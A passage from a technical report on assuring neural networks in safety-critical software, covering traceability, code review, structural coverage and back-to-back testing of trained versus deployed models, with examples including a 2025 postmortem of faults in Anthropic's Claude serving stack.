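### From the model down to the code

The links below the trained model are much easier to make. A converter can keep a list showing which operation in the deployed model came from which operation in the trained one, and where each weight went. Such a list shows what corresponds to what. It does not show that the corresponding items compute the same thing, as some of the changes described earlier make clear:

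| In the trained model | In the deployed model | Would the links show a problem? | Do the outputs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight of −0.2 | The integer −1, which stands for −0.25 | No | Yes: the node gives 1.25 instead of 1.4 |
| Add 0.3, then subtract 0.1 | Add 0.2 | No: two operations link to one | Sometimes, through rounding |
| Rearrange eight values | Rearrange eight values, in the wrong order | No | Yes, badly |
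| Take the absolute value | Nothing, because the compiler removed it as dead code | Yes: an operation has no counterpart | Yes, for negative values |

Only the missing absolute value would leave an empty cell. A reviewer might not object even to that, because optimisers often remove dead code legitimately, and the record would probably list dead-code removal as the reason.

Engineers could add the expected numerical error to each link, such as the 0.05 difference between the weight of −0.2 and its stored value. This would make the links more informative, but someone would still have to calculate or test how thousands of such errors combine for a given input.

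Durand and colleagues, who worked on a network that finds runways in camera images, write that tracing the architecture, weights and settings lets them easily verify that the executable corresponds to the model they converted. They accept that conversion may quantise the weights, because the conversion is deterministic and they measure the final performance on the deployed model. The first reason is weak, because a deterministic converter that turns −0.2 into −0.25 does so every time, and repeating the conversion confirms only that the error is stable. The second reason is much better, because the measurement could reveal a change in behaviour that the trace could not.

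### Tracing the training data

If weights cannot be linked to requirements, perhaps the training data can. Aravantinos and Diehl considered how to do this for a requirement such as "the function shall recognise obstacles in urban context". Linking every image directly to that requirement would be easy but pointless, because an identical link for every image would not justify any particular one. They therefore suggest adding a document called a "domain coverage model", which divides the urban world into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers then link each image to a part and each part to the requirement. A part's description is probably too broad if a huge number of images link to it, and too narrow if hardly any do.

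Links of this kind can reveal that the data contain no roundabouts, or that someone has added pictures of motorways that no requirement calls for. They do not reveal what the network learned from the pictures. Every photograph of a bear in the snow may have a proper justification, and the network may still learn to look for snow instead of the bear. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer objected, fairly, that the domain model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements, but praised other parts of the proposal.

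Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues put much the same idea into practice for the Level C sign reader. They wrote separate requirements for the data, covering airports, weather, time of day, distance and camera position. They tagged each image accordingly and built a tool, DataTrace, that links the tags to the requirements and counts the images under each. The published matrix lists 228 images in fair weather, 108 in rain, 96 in fog and 48 in snow, a total of 480. The counts for the four times of day add up to 552, so 72 images apparently have no weather tag, the kind of gap that tracing is good at exposing. Another proposal, *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), addresses the earlier step of helping engineers with little machine-learning experience work out what their data must satisfy.

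Aravantinos and Diehl mention that software could also link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They dismiss this as irrelevant in practice, because a reviewer who cannot interpret a weight will learn nothing from a list of those examples.

A recent system avoids that difficulty by linking training examples to *outputs*. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, describe FG-Trac, which records when and how a training program used each example. At chosen points during training, known as checkpoints, it also calculates how much one example affects the model's answer on another. For each example, the program works out the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss on that example responds to a small change in each weight. It then multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results:

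influence of j on i = sum over checkpoints of (gradient for i) · (gradient for j)

If two examples have gradients of (2, −1) and (1, −1) at one checkpoint of a network with two weights, their score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. The positive score means that both examples move the weights in similar directions, so training on one helps with the other. Gradients of (2, −1) and (−1, 0) give a score of −2, so training on one example makes the model worse on the other.

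In a test on a standard set of 60,000 small pictures, a randomly chosen deer picture had scores of about 9 to 12 for the deer pictures it helped most, and about −1.6 for some frogs, cats and horses. Recording these scores added less than 2% to the training time. For a more complex network that diagnosed brain conditions from scans, each round of training took two and a half to three times as long with recording. FG-Trac also stores a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs on a blockchain, so nobody can later alter them undetected. It does not protect against an operator who bypasses the logging.

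FG-Trac could help investigators explain a behaviour that somebody has already found. If an animal detector mistakes a dog in the snow for a bear, the scores might point them to the snowy bear pictures that led to the mistake. But they need the picture of the dog to start with, and the method offers no way to search for behaviour that nobody has thought of. Because FG-Trac calculates influence during training, its scores also would not reflect a fault that a compiler introduces afterwards.

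### Recording how each version was made

Developers usually arrive at a network by trial and error, changing the architecture or the training settings and testing the result. Aravantinos and Diehl propose to trace these decisions, reasoning that a reviewer can understand an engineer's reasons even if the weights are incomprehensible. Engineers would link each version to the one before it and record a measured score showing that the new version is better. The score should reflect the purpose of the system. For example, mistaking a car for a pedestrian might be acceptable, but not the reverse.

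Such a history can expose a change that nobody justified or that made the score worse. It cannot reveal behaviour that the score does not measure, and an unwanted behaviour can even appear in it as an improvement. For example, if most bears in the test pictures stand in snow, a version that has learned to identify bears by the snow will score higher than its predecessor, and the engineers will record an improvement.

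The history is also easy to fake, as Aravantinos and Diehl admit. A developer could hand over only the last version and claim to have got it right first time. Requiring every history to start from an approved simple network and add one layer at a time could make this harder, but some designs only show their benefits after several additions. The proposal also does not cover implementation, since the paper excludes binary code and its installation on hardware.

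Durand and colleagues focus more on being able to rebuild any version exactly than on the reasons for each change. They list what this requires: the data and labels, the architecture and weights (including the initial weights), the training settings, the hardware and software, and the starting values for the random-number generators. They identify each piece of data by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so any edit or corruption changes the code. They also keep the final test images away from the developers and use the records to confirm that none was used in development, because a network can do well on images it has already seen and fail on new ones.

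For the implementation stage, a similar record would have to include the version and settings of each converter, optimiser and compiler, the input sample used for static quantisation, and the target processor. A team that learns of a compiler bug can then quickly list the deployed models it might affect. Comparing file-format versions before and after optimisation would also have exposed the silent upgrades that Louloudakis and Rajan found, but not their effect on the rankings.

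### Is traceability still needed?

Traceability still matters for machine learning, even though the upward links fail. Every test result is about a particular file, and without reliable records nobody can be sure that the file on the aircraft is the one that passed. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a machine-learning system at any assurance level can meet DO-178C's objectives for configuration control, the practice of tracking versions and controlling changes to them. The main adjustment is for the size of the data. In the sign-reader project, they kept the images on a server and put only small text files pointing to them under ordinary version control.

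European guidance treats such records as necessary but not sufficient. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to document the whole path from raw data to deployed model, partly so that engineers can find the cause of an anomaly. It also expects them to document any transformation between the training environment and the operational one, and to demonstrate that it does not degrade the model's behaviour, which would be unnecessary if the documents alone could reveal a change.

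How much tracing is necessary depends on which model the team tests. Durand and colleagues want to treat the deployed model as a black box and judge it by its performance. They argue that certification then strictly needs only the records that identify the model and the final test data, and that tracing the training data is good internal practice but may be less critical. A team that tests the trained model and applies the results to the deployed one also needs a full record of the implementation, to show that the deployed model came from the trained one, and separate evidence that the two behave alike.

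## Why do human review and full code coverage miss unintended behaviour?

Besides tracing the code, engineers review it and measure how much of it the tests have run. Neither check works well on a neural network, because the same few lines of code produce all its behaviour, intended or not.

### What a reviewer sees

Here is the smoke network from the previous section in slightly simplified C. The array `in` holds the two detector readings.

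```
 1  w = { {1, 1}, {1, -1}, {-1, 1} };
 2  for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
 3      sum = 0;
 4      for (j = 0; j < 2; j++)
 5          sum = sum + w[i][j] * in[j];
 6      if (sum < 0)
 7          sum = 0;
 8      h[i] = sum;
 9  }
10  output = h[0] + h[1] + h[2];
11  warning = (output >= 1);
```

Line 1 contains the weights, two for each of the three nodes. Lines 2 to 9 implement the layer with two loops, a multiplication, an addition and the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. A reviewer can confirm that the loops visit every node and every reading, and that line 5 does the right arithmetic. The program still warns of smoke when faulty detectors report −2 and −0.5, and the reviewer cannot point to a wrong line.

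Suppose the last weight changes from 1 to 0.1. Lines 2 to 11 stay the same, but for readings of 0.2 and 0.7 the output falls from 1.4 to 0.9, so the system misses real smoke. A reviewer might ask about the 0.1 because it looks odd in this tidy array. But most trained networks contain weights like −0.2174 and 0.0831, and none of them looks more suspicious than its neighbours.

In a bigger network, the array grows but the loops barely change. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, cites a recommended inspection speed of about one 300-word page an hour. If each parameter counts as a word, the smallest network in Vidot and colleagues' table, with 13,000 parameters, would take about 43 hours to read. The largest, with 138 million, would take one full-time reader more than 200 years. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of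 parameters.

The bigger obstacle is that a reviewer who spent the 43 hours reading every number would still not know what the network does with a particular input. Finding out means calculating the output, which is testing or mathematical analysis, not review. Reviewers could confirm that the weights in the code match those in the trained model, but a file comparison does that faster, and the stored numbers differ after quantisation anyway.

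Traditional analysis assumes that people can infer what software does from its source code. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan argue that this assumption fails for machine learning because the design determines how a system learns but not what it learns.

Car makers have the same difficulty. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined the software techniques in the main safety standard for road vehicles, including 34 that apply to individual components. They concluded that engineers cannot use a walk-through, in which someone leads colleagues through the code, directly on a neural network, because people cannot interpret the network. Some coding rules, such as the one against using a variable name for several purposes, have no counterpart in a trained network. Techniques that ignore a component's internals, such as testing extreme values,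 work without modification.

### The reviewed code is not the program that runs

Many developers never write loops like those above. They define a network in a framework such as PyTorch, where a whole layer takes one line, and leave the rest to converters, optimisers and compilers. In one of the PyTorch bugs described earlier, the compiler deleted a necessary absolute-value calculation. A reviewer would have seen the calculation in the network's definition and approved it.

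If the compiler produces readable code, reviewers could read that instead, but it is harder to compare with the model because the compiler has rearranged the loops for speed, and it contains the same uninterpretable weights. Reading the compiler itself would be a much bigger job.

Ordinary compilers also change code after people have reviewed it, and aviation relies on checks of the object code, rather than source review, to catch compiler errors. Source review is a weaker check for neural networks because their tools make more changes, some of them deliberate approximations.

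### How many defects do reviewers find?

Reviewers miss many defects even in ordinary code. Wagner drew on 68 papers about finding defects and reported that inspections of code and other documents found 34% of the defects present on average (median 30%), while testing found about half. The results for inspections ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how people carry them out. The averages are rules of thumb because Wagner weighted every result equally, regardless of sample size.

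In one study in the survey, readers missed 29% of the computation faults, fewer than either kind of testing missed, but 79% of the data faults. The data category covers ordinary programming mistakes, not learned weights, so the 79% figure is not direct evidence about networks.

A more recent experiment gives a somewhat higher rate. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from poor documentation to logic errors, in programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator. Across 72 reviews, 29 developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, both when they worked without help and when they started from a review by GPT-4. The AI's review already listed 42% of the problems on average, and developers who started from it mostly commented on the places it had pointed out and found little else.

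One of the planted bugs was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. Anyone who knows what hexadecimal means can see that the 8 is wrong, but a reviewer has no comparable knowledge for seeing that a weight should be −0.2174 and not −0.2714.

Reviewers also depend heavily on recognising familiar patterns. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code came in two versions, each with a different security flaw. The first had a textbook flaw that let an attacker enter database commands in an input field, and 52 of 80 reviewers found it. The second accepted a negative number that gave the user an unfair benefit, and only 14 of 66 reviewers noticed. The researchers then told participants that the code contained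 a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 found it, but 60 still did not.

The holiday program and the smoke network have similar faults, since both do something nobody asked for when an input is negative. A reviewer of the holiday program could find the place where a check was missing. A reviewer of the smoke network might also ask why nothing rejects negative readings, but would have to do the arithmetic to discover that some of them cause a false alarm.

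None of these experiments involved reviewing a neural network, and aviation reviews are more formal than most, with written requirements to compare the code against. The detection rates therefore don't transfer directly. The argument about networks doesn't depend on those rates, because even a reviewer who caught every coding error would approve lines 2 to 11 of the smoke program, which contain no coding errors.

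Two experiments from 2026 studied how people review code that they believe an AI wrote, but neither counted missed defects. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code written by people, some of it labelled as AI-generated. They looked longer at the labelled sections but did not scan them more thoroughly. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) had 125 students and professionals choose between pairs of patches, and found signs that some switched to the patch they believed a person had written.

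AI reviewers are improving quickly and already find defects that people overlook. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 reviewed 240 proposed code changes and spotted only 10% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. But about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems that people had apparently not mentioned. Newer models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model five months older. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after accepting the change.

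This makes AI a useful second reader for ordinary code, but more skilful reading does not help if the behaviour isn't visible in the text. The AI reviewers in this test mostly read and searched, and the best one ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. An AI might well find unwanted behaviour by running a network on many inputs, but that would be testing the network rather than reviewing its code.

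### How coverage exposes unrequested code

DO-178C's structural coverage process requires developers to write tests from the requirements and then check which parts of the code those tests never reached. An unreached part may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something no requirement calls for. A tester who writes a test only to reach that code raises the coverage score without finding out why the requirements-based tests missed it.

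The standard uses three coverage measures. Statement coverage, required from Level C upwards, means that the tests have run every statement at least once. Decision coverage, added at Level B, means that every true-or-false decision has come out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), added at Level A, means that the tests have also shown that each condition within a decision can change the result while the others stay fixed.

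The gear warning from the first section shows why the stricter measures exist. Its forgotten workshop switch had a line to itself, which statement coverage would have exposed. Suppose the programmer had instead written everything as one statement:

```
warning = (height < 1000 && gear_locked == 0 && bench_mode == 0);
```

Any test at all now runs the whole statement. Two tests with the gear unlocked, one at 900 feet and one at 1,100, make the warning come on and stay off, which satisfies decision coverage too. The switch remains hidden. For three conditions joined by "and", MC/DC requires these four tests, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain:

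| Test | height < 1000 | gear_locked == 0 | bench_mode == 0 | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | on |
| 2 | false | true | true | off |
| 3 | true | false | true | off |
| 4 | true | true | false | off |

Comparing tests 1 and 2 shows the effect of height, and comparing tests 1 and 3 shows the effect of the gear. Those three tests follow from the original requirements, but test 4 does not, so someone has to ask why the program contains a condition that no requirement explains.

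Testing every combination would take eight tests here, whereas MC/DC needs only four. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC needs 11 tests instead of 1,024. Hayhurst and Veerhusen also quote the official rationale for combining coverage analysis with requirements-based tests. If the tests show that the program does everything intended, and the analysis shows that they exercised all the code, engineers can be more confident that it has no unintended functions. Many developers complained about the cost of MC/DC, but Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a case study in which the extra tests found important errors.

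Coverage has always been a substitute for a better way to judge software quality. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write that aviation relies on coverage partly because nobody has managed to define an objective measure of software quality, and because it is dangerous to draw conclusions about quality without testing every possible input.

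### Why one input can cover a whole network

Running the smoke network once, with readings of 0.7 and 0.2, has this effect on its layer:

| Node | Sum after line 5 | Is the sum below zero? | Does line 7 run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h[0] | 0.9 | No | No |
| h[1] | 0.5 | No | No |
| h[2] | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

Every statement in the layer has now run. The decision on line 6 has been both true and false, and so have the two loop conditions, which become false when their loops end. Each decision contains only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing more. A single input has therefore fully covered the layer by all three measures.

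Line 11, which compares the output with the threshold, needs one more test in which the warning stays off, such as readings of 0.1 and 0.1. With these two tests, the program meets even the Level A coverage requirement, and it passes both. It would also pass both if the last weight were 0.1 instead of 1, so a detector can have full coverage and pass every test but still miss real smoke.

A sensible tester would try a case in which the second detector reads higher, and would catch the bad weight. DO-178C also calls for tests with abnormal values, which might reveal the false alarm for negative readings. But the coverage results would not point to either case, so the tester would have to think of them independently. That is manageable for two smoke detectors but much harder for a network that has to recognise runways in photographs.

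*DeepXplore* (2017) reports experiments on real networks in which ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of the Python code for every network tested. Dmitriev and colleagues quote a similar result for a single random input. They conclude that developers can meet DO-178C's coverage objectives for a network, but that the results are generally not representative, because the control flow is very simple and the behaviour depends on the arrays of weights. Cofer also argues that 100% coverage is too easy to reach for a network and cannot reveal unintended behaviour or a shortage of training data.

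In the gear warning, different behaviour usually comes from a different path through the code, or at least a different combination of conditions. An unrequested feature therefore tends to add paths or combinations that the tests have not exercised. A network runs the same instructions for nearly every input, and differences in its behaviour come from the numbers used in the calculation. Adding a million weights makes the loops run longer but adds no branches or conditions for coverage analysis to measure.

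Coverage results depend partly on how the code is written. If engineers replaced the loop with separate lines for each node, decision coverage would require a test in which the first node's sum, x + y, is below zero. Ordinary smoke readings are never negative, so the analysis would show that this case was untested. But readings of −0.1 and −0.1 would meet the requirement without causing a false alarm, so testing could still miss the fault. Counting coverage node by node is close to neuron coverage, one of the measures researchers have proposed specifically for networks.

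Full coverage also can't show whether the model changed during implementation. If a compiler puts eight values in the wrong order, the faulty instructions run on every input. A rounded weight is likewise used in every calculation. Neither change leaves any code untested, but comparing the output with the trained model's could reveal both.

Goodloe argues in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that, without a precise specification or a good measure of coverage, engineers cannot test that a system performs its intended function and has no unintended behaviour. He makes an exception for tasks that people know how to specify, such as avoiding collisions between aircraft.

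### What review and static analysis do catch

A deployed network also needs a lot of ordinary code that reads sensors, prepares inputs, reserves memory and acts on the result. Review works as well on this code as on any other. Suppose the smoke detectors report percentages and the network expects fractions. A clean-air reading of 2% should enter the network as 0.02. If the programmer forgot to divide by 100, it enters as 2, the output is 4 and the system raises a false alarm. A reviewer who compares the code with the detector's documentation can spot the missing division.

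The loops that do the arithmetic also deserve careful review, because a mistake there affects every answer. They are short, and the same routine can serve many networks. Once engineers have verified that it multiplies and adds correctly, they can replace the weights without verifying it again, provided the new values stay within the range it can handle.

Static analysis tools check code without running it, and they are well suited to finding errors of the following kinds:

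- **Overflow.** A quantised network may multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in a 16-bit variable, which can hold at most 32,767. Three products of 127 × 127 add up to 48,387. On a typical processor the total wraps round to −17,149, and lines 6 and 7 then turn it into zero, so the node with the strongest response appears to have none.
- **Invalid numbers.** A failed calculation can produce a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Any comparison of NaN with a number using "less than" or "at least" is false. If one smoke reading is NaN, line 6 does not replace it with zero, the output is also NaN, and line 11 leaves the warning off.
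- **Indexing errors.** If line 4 said `j <= 2` instead of `j < 2`, the program would read a third input that does not exist. If that part of memory happened to contain zero during testing, the extra product would add nothing and every test would pass.

These errors can be harder to judge in a network than in ordinary software. Khlaaf and Ryan point out that the purpose of an array in a conventional program is usually fairly clear, so an engineer can work out what a stray value would do. In a network, the effect depends on how sensitive the model is to that value. They also cite an earlier study of robot navigation in which a NaN error caused uncontrolled acceleration.

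Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace, a commercial analysis tool, on the C and C++ code of the object detector YOLO. The tool reported memory leaks and possible divisions by zero in the training code. It also found many places where the program freed memory without checking that it was valid to do so, which could make the program load wrong but plausible weights. In a demonstration program for live video, one part of the code could display an image while another part was still processing it, so the detector might receive corrupted data and miss an object.

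They concluded that traditional static analysis still applies to the supporting software and could strengthen the case for using it. But the tools have limits even there. Wagner reports a study in which three Java tools together found 81% of the known defects in several projects, but only 22% of the most severe ones. On average, two thirds of the tools' warnings were false alarms.

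## Does comparing the trained and deployed models find the differences?

Engineers can compare a deployed model's outputs with the trained model's on the same inputs to look for errors in its weights and operations that nobody could find by reading its code. This is called back-to-back testing, a form of differential testing, which compares two programs that should behave alike. It catches many implementation faults, including some that nobody thought to look for. When the outputs match, the strength of that evidence depends on the inputs tested, and no number of inputs will reveal a fault that both models share.

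### Running both models on the same inputs

Suppose a conversion tool has changed the weight on the second reading in the smoke network's third node from 1 to 0.1. A tester feeds the same pairs of readings to the trained and deployed models. For 0.7 and 0.2, both models output 1.4. For 0.2 and 0.7, the trained model outputs 1.4 but the deployed model outputs only 0.9, because its third node's sum is 0.07 − 0.2, which is negative and becomes zero. The tester can tell from this difference that something went wrong during implementation, without working out the right output or knowing what the network is for.

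*Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists two main difficulties with differential testing: when two systems disagree, it is unclear which one is wrong, and the result depends on the quality of the test inputs. The first mostly disappears here, because engineers who have already accepted the trained model can treat its output as the expected answer. The inputs also need no labels, so a team can use every image its cameras have recorded without paying anyone to mark the runways.

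Testers must decide how large a difference to accept, since rounding alone will make many outputs differ slightly. They can measure this harmless variation, for example by running the trained model on several processors, and set the tolerance a little above it. Or they can base the tolerance on how much error is acceptable in the system's use. If the system estimates distance from the size of a box, and a 2% error in distance is acceptable, the box sizes may differ by roughly 2%.

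A single tolerance for the whole implementation can hide faults. Suppose compilation normally moves a model's scores by up to 0.000001 and quantisation moves them by up to 0.05. Testers who compare only the first and last versions have to accept differences of up to 0.05, so they will miss a compiler bug that shifts a score by 0.01. If they compare the versions before and after each step, they can keep the strict tolerance for every step except quantisation.

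Invalid numbers need a separate check. A test that fails only when the difference exceeds the tolerance will pass a model whose output is NaN, because such comparisons with NaN are always false. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025), which compares the same models across frameworks, counts a defect whenever some frameworks produce an invalid number or crash and others do not.

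*DeepXplore* notes that differential testing can detect an error only if at least one network gives a different result. For faulty readings of −2 and −0.5, the trained smoke network and a perfectly converted copy both give 1.5, which is a false alarm, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

The two models can also share an implementation fault. If both receive their readings through the same input code, and that code doesn't convert percentages to fractions, both will be wrong by the same amount. The reference should therefore share as little software as possible with the deployed program, and the comparison should start from raw sensor data. This isn't always practical. *Challenges and Practices of Deep Learning Model Reengineering* (2023) describes a computer-vision team that rebuilt published models and expected matching outputs up to rounding error. The team found it simpler to check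 the data-preparation code, which includes random steps, by looking at the resulting images.

### Finding the layer where the outputs diverge

Engineers cannot tell from a difference in the final output which step caused it, so they compare the two models' outputs layer by layer. An early tool, CRADLE, did this across frameworks. But a wrong output from one layer also affects the outputs of the layers after it, and *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) warns that the method can therefore identify the wrong layer as the cause.

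*Muffin* (2022) looks for a sudden jump instead. It measures the largest difference between the two versions' outputs at each layer, treats differences below about 0.000001 as normal, and checks how much the difference changes from one layer to the next. With invented numbers:

| Layer | Largest difference | Growth since the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000002 | – |
| 2 | 0.0000003 | 1.5 times |
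| 3 | 0.02 | about 67,000 times |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.5 times |

Layer 4 has the largest difference, but the fault is probably in layer 3. Engineers can confirm this by giving both versions of layer 3 the same input.

The method works less well after heavy optimisation. If a compiler has fused two layers, the deployed model may never produce the first layer's output. Configuring the compiler to save that output can prevent the fusion, and the comparison then misses any bug the fusion caused.

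### What a clean result proves

Suppose the models agree on all N test inputs. If they disagree on a fraction p of the inputs the system will meet, and the testers drew theirs independently from that same population, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/N.

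| Inputs without a disagreement | Upper bound on the rate | At ten images a second, the bound allows one disagreement every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 3 seconds |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 9 hours |

Chen and colleagues saw no changed label on 100 images, so the true rate of change could still be as high as 3% in each setting. Comparing the models on a million images would give far better evidence and would mostly take computing time, since the images don't need to be labelled.

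The inputs have to be independent, however. A camera that records ten images a second collects a million in about 28 hours, but each image is almost the same as the one before. If the recording consists of 800 landings, the million images may be little more informative than 800 independent ones, in which case the bound is closer to 3/800, or 0.4%. Testers also need fresh inputs after fixing a fault, because the old ones have already influenced the program.

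The bound applies to the average over all images, so the deployed model can have a low overall disagreement rate and still fail every time in a rare condition. Suppose low sun on snow appears in two of every million images and produces internal values that static quantisation cuts off. The deployed model could be wrong on every such image and still have a 14% chance of passing a million-image test. A crew flying towards low sun over snow would get wrong answers for as long as the glare lasted. Testing 10,000 independent images of low sun on snow would bound the disagreement rate in that condition at 3 in 10,000, but testers can only do this for conditions they have thought of. The calculation gives no bound for inputs unlike any in the sample, such as those from a new camera.

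### Searching for disagreements

Testers can search for a disagreement between the two models instead of waiting for one to turn up. This is harder than with two independently trained networks, because a trained model and its deployed version are usually very similar, and *DeepXplore* found that the more alike two networks' decision boundaries are, the harder it is to find an input they classify differently. Searching near those boundaries helps, because a tiny deviation there can change the result. Chen and colleagues found changed labels in 31 popular models this way.

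DFLARE, the tool in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021), searches for images that a compressed model classifies differently from the original model. The paper cites a study in which retraining compressed models on such images did little to reduce their disagreement with the originals.

A search can prove that disagreements exist, but it gives little information about how often they will occur in use, and a search that finds none gives no upper bound on their rate, such as 3/N. Testers therefore need random samples as well.

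Another approach is to vary the model. *Muffin* generates networks with many different structures and runs each in several frameworks, which exposed 39 new bugs. This tests the tools on combinations of layers that a single product would never contain, so it can find a compiler bug before anyone's model depends on the faulty code. A team still has to test its own model, since the generated networks may not include its combination of layers.

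### Three faults in the Claude service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, shows how a company can miss implementation faults even when it has strong reasons to look for them. Anthropic runs its Claude language models on three kinds of processor, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and requires the versions to meet what it calls strict equivalence standards. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped.

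| Fault | What triggered it | Models affected | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | A routing error from 5 August; a load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Deployed corrected routing on 4 September |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in English answers | A misconfiguration of the Google-processor (TPU) servers on 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August; Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Reversed the change on 2 September |
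| Wrong choice of tokens | New selection code exposed a compiler bug; the postmortem dates it to both 25 and 26 August | Haiku 3.5, confirmed, until 4 September; Opus 3, suspected, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Reversed the change, then replaced the faulty operation |

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some had many misrouted, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

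The compiler fault began with an earlier workaround. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one at random from the likeliest, typically those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the probability. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token, even at the setting where the program should always choose it, so they added a workaround.

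The cause was a mismatch in precision. The models calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but Google's compiler, XLA, was allowed to do some of the operations in 32 bits for speed. In a simplified, invented example, one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.4805 in 32 bits. The next keeps only tokens whose probability reaches that value, but it uses the 16-bit version of the best token's probability, about 0.48047, and so drops that token.

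In August 2025, the engineers deployed a rewrite that corrected the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. The workaround had also masked a second bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens and is supposed to make mistakes only about the least probable of them. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

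Before a release, Anthropic usually ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small share of the service. These checks missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not change the final answer. Anthropic also admitted in its postmortem that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

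Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also worked with the XLA team on the compiler bug. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and planned to run evaluations continuously on the live service.

A back-to-back test could probably have caught the top-k bug, because the same code returned correct results on an ordinary processor. But testers would have had to use the live service's batch sizes and settings, with debugging tools off. A million prompts sent one at a time might all have passed, so in a case like this an "input" in the 3/N calculation must include everything the output depends on. Comparing models before release would not have found the routing error, which only tests on live traffic could have revealed. Three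 faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 were in the product around the model, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company's evaluations again failed to reproduce them at first.

### Comparing companies that host the same model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies may run it for customers, each with its own hardware and software. Public comparisons of these hosts are a rough back-to-back test.

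*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses one such comparison, in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics competition 32 times on each host of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Several hosts had a median score of 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7%. Azure was using an old version of the serving software vLLM that ignored the customer's setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so every request ran at "medium" instead of "high". After a fix, Azure also reached 93.3%. Equal scores are only limited evidence that two versions behave the same, since they can get the same number of answers right and still behave differently elsewhere.

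Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, built a more specific test after finding that its K2 model performed inconsistently across hosts. The test, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and checks whether the model calls external tools in the same cases, and in the same format, as on Moonshot's own service. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity.

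A broader set of checks followed in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd results came from hosts using the wrong settings for choosing tokens, but subtler differences from the official service were also widespread. The new checks first confirm that a host enforces the right settings. One test uses long outputs to catch quantisation damage and memory bugs that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

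### Statistical tests on the text

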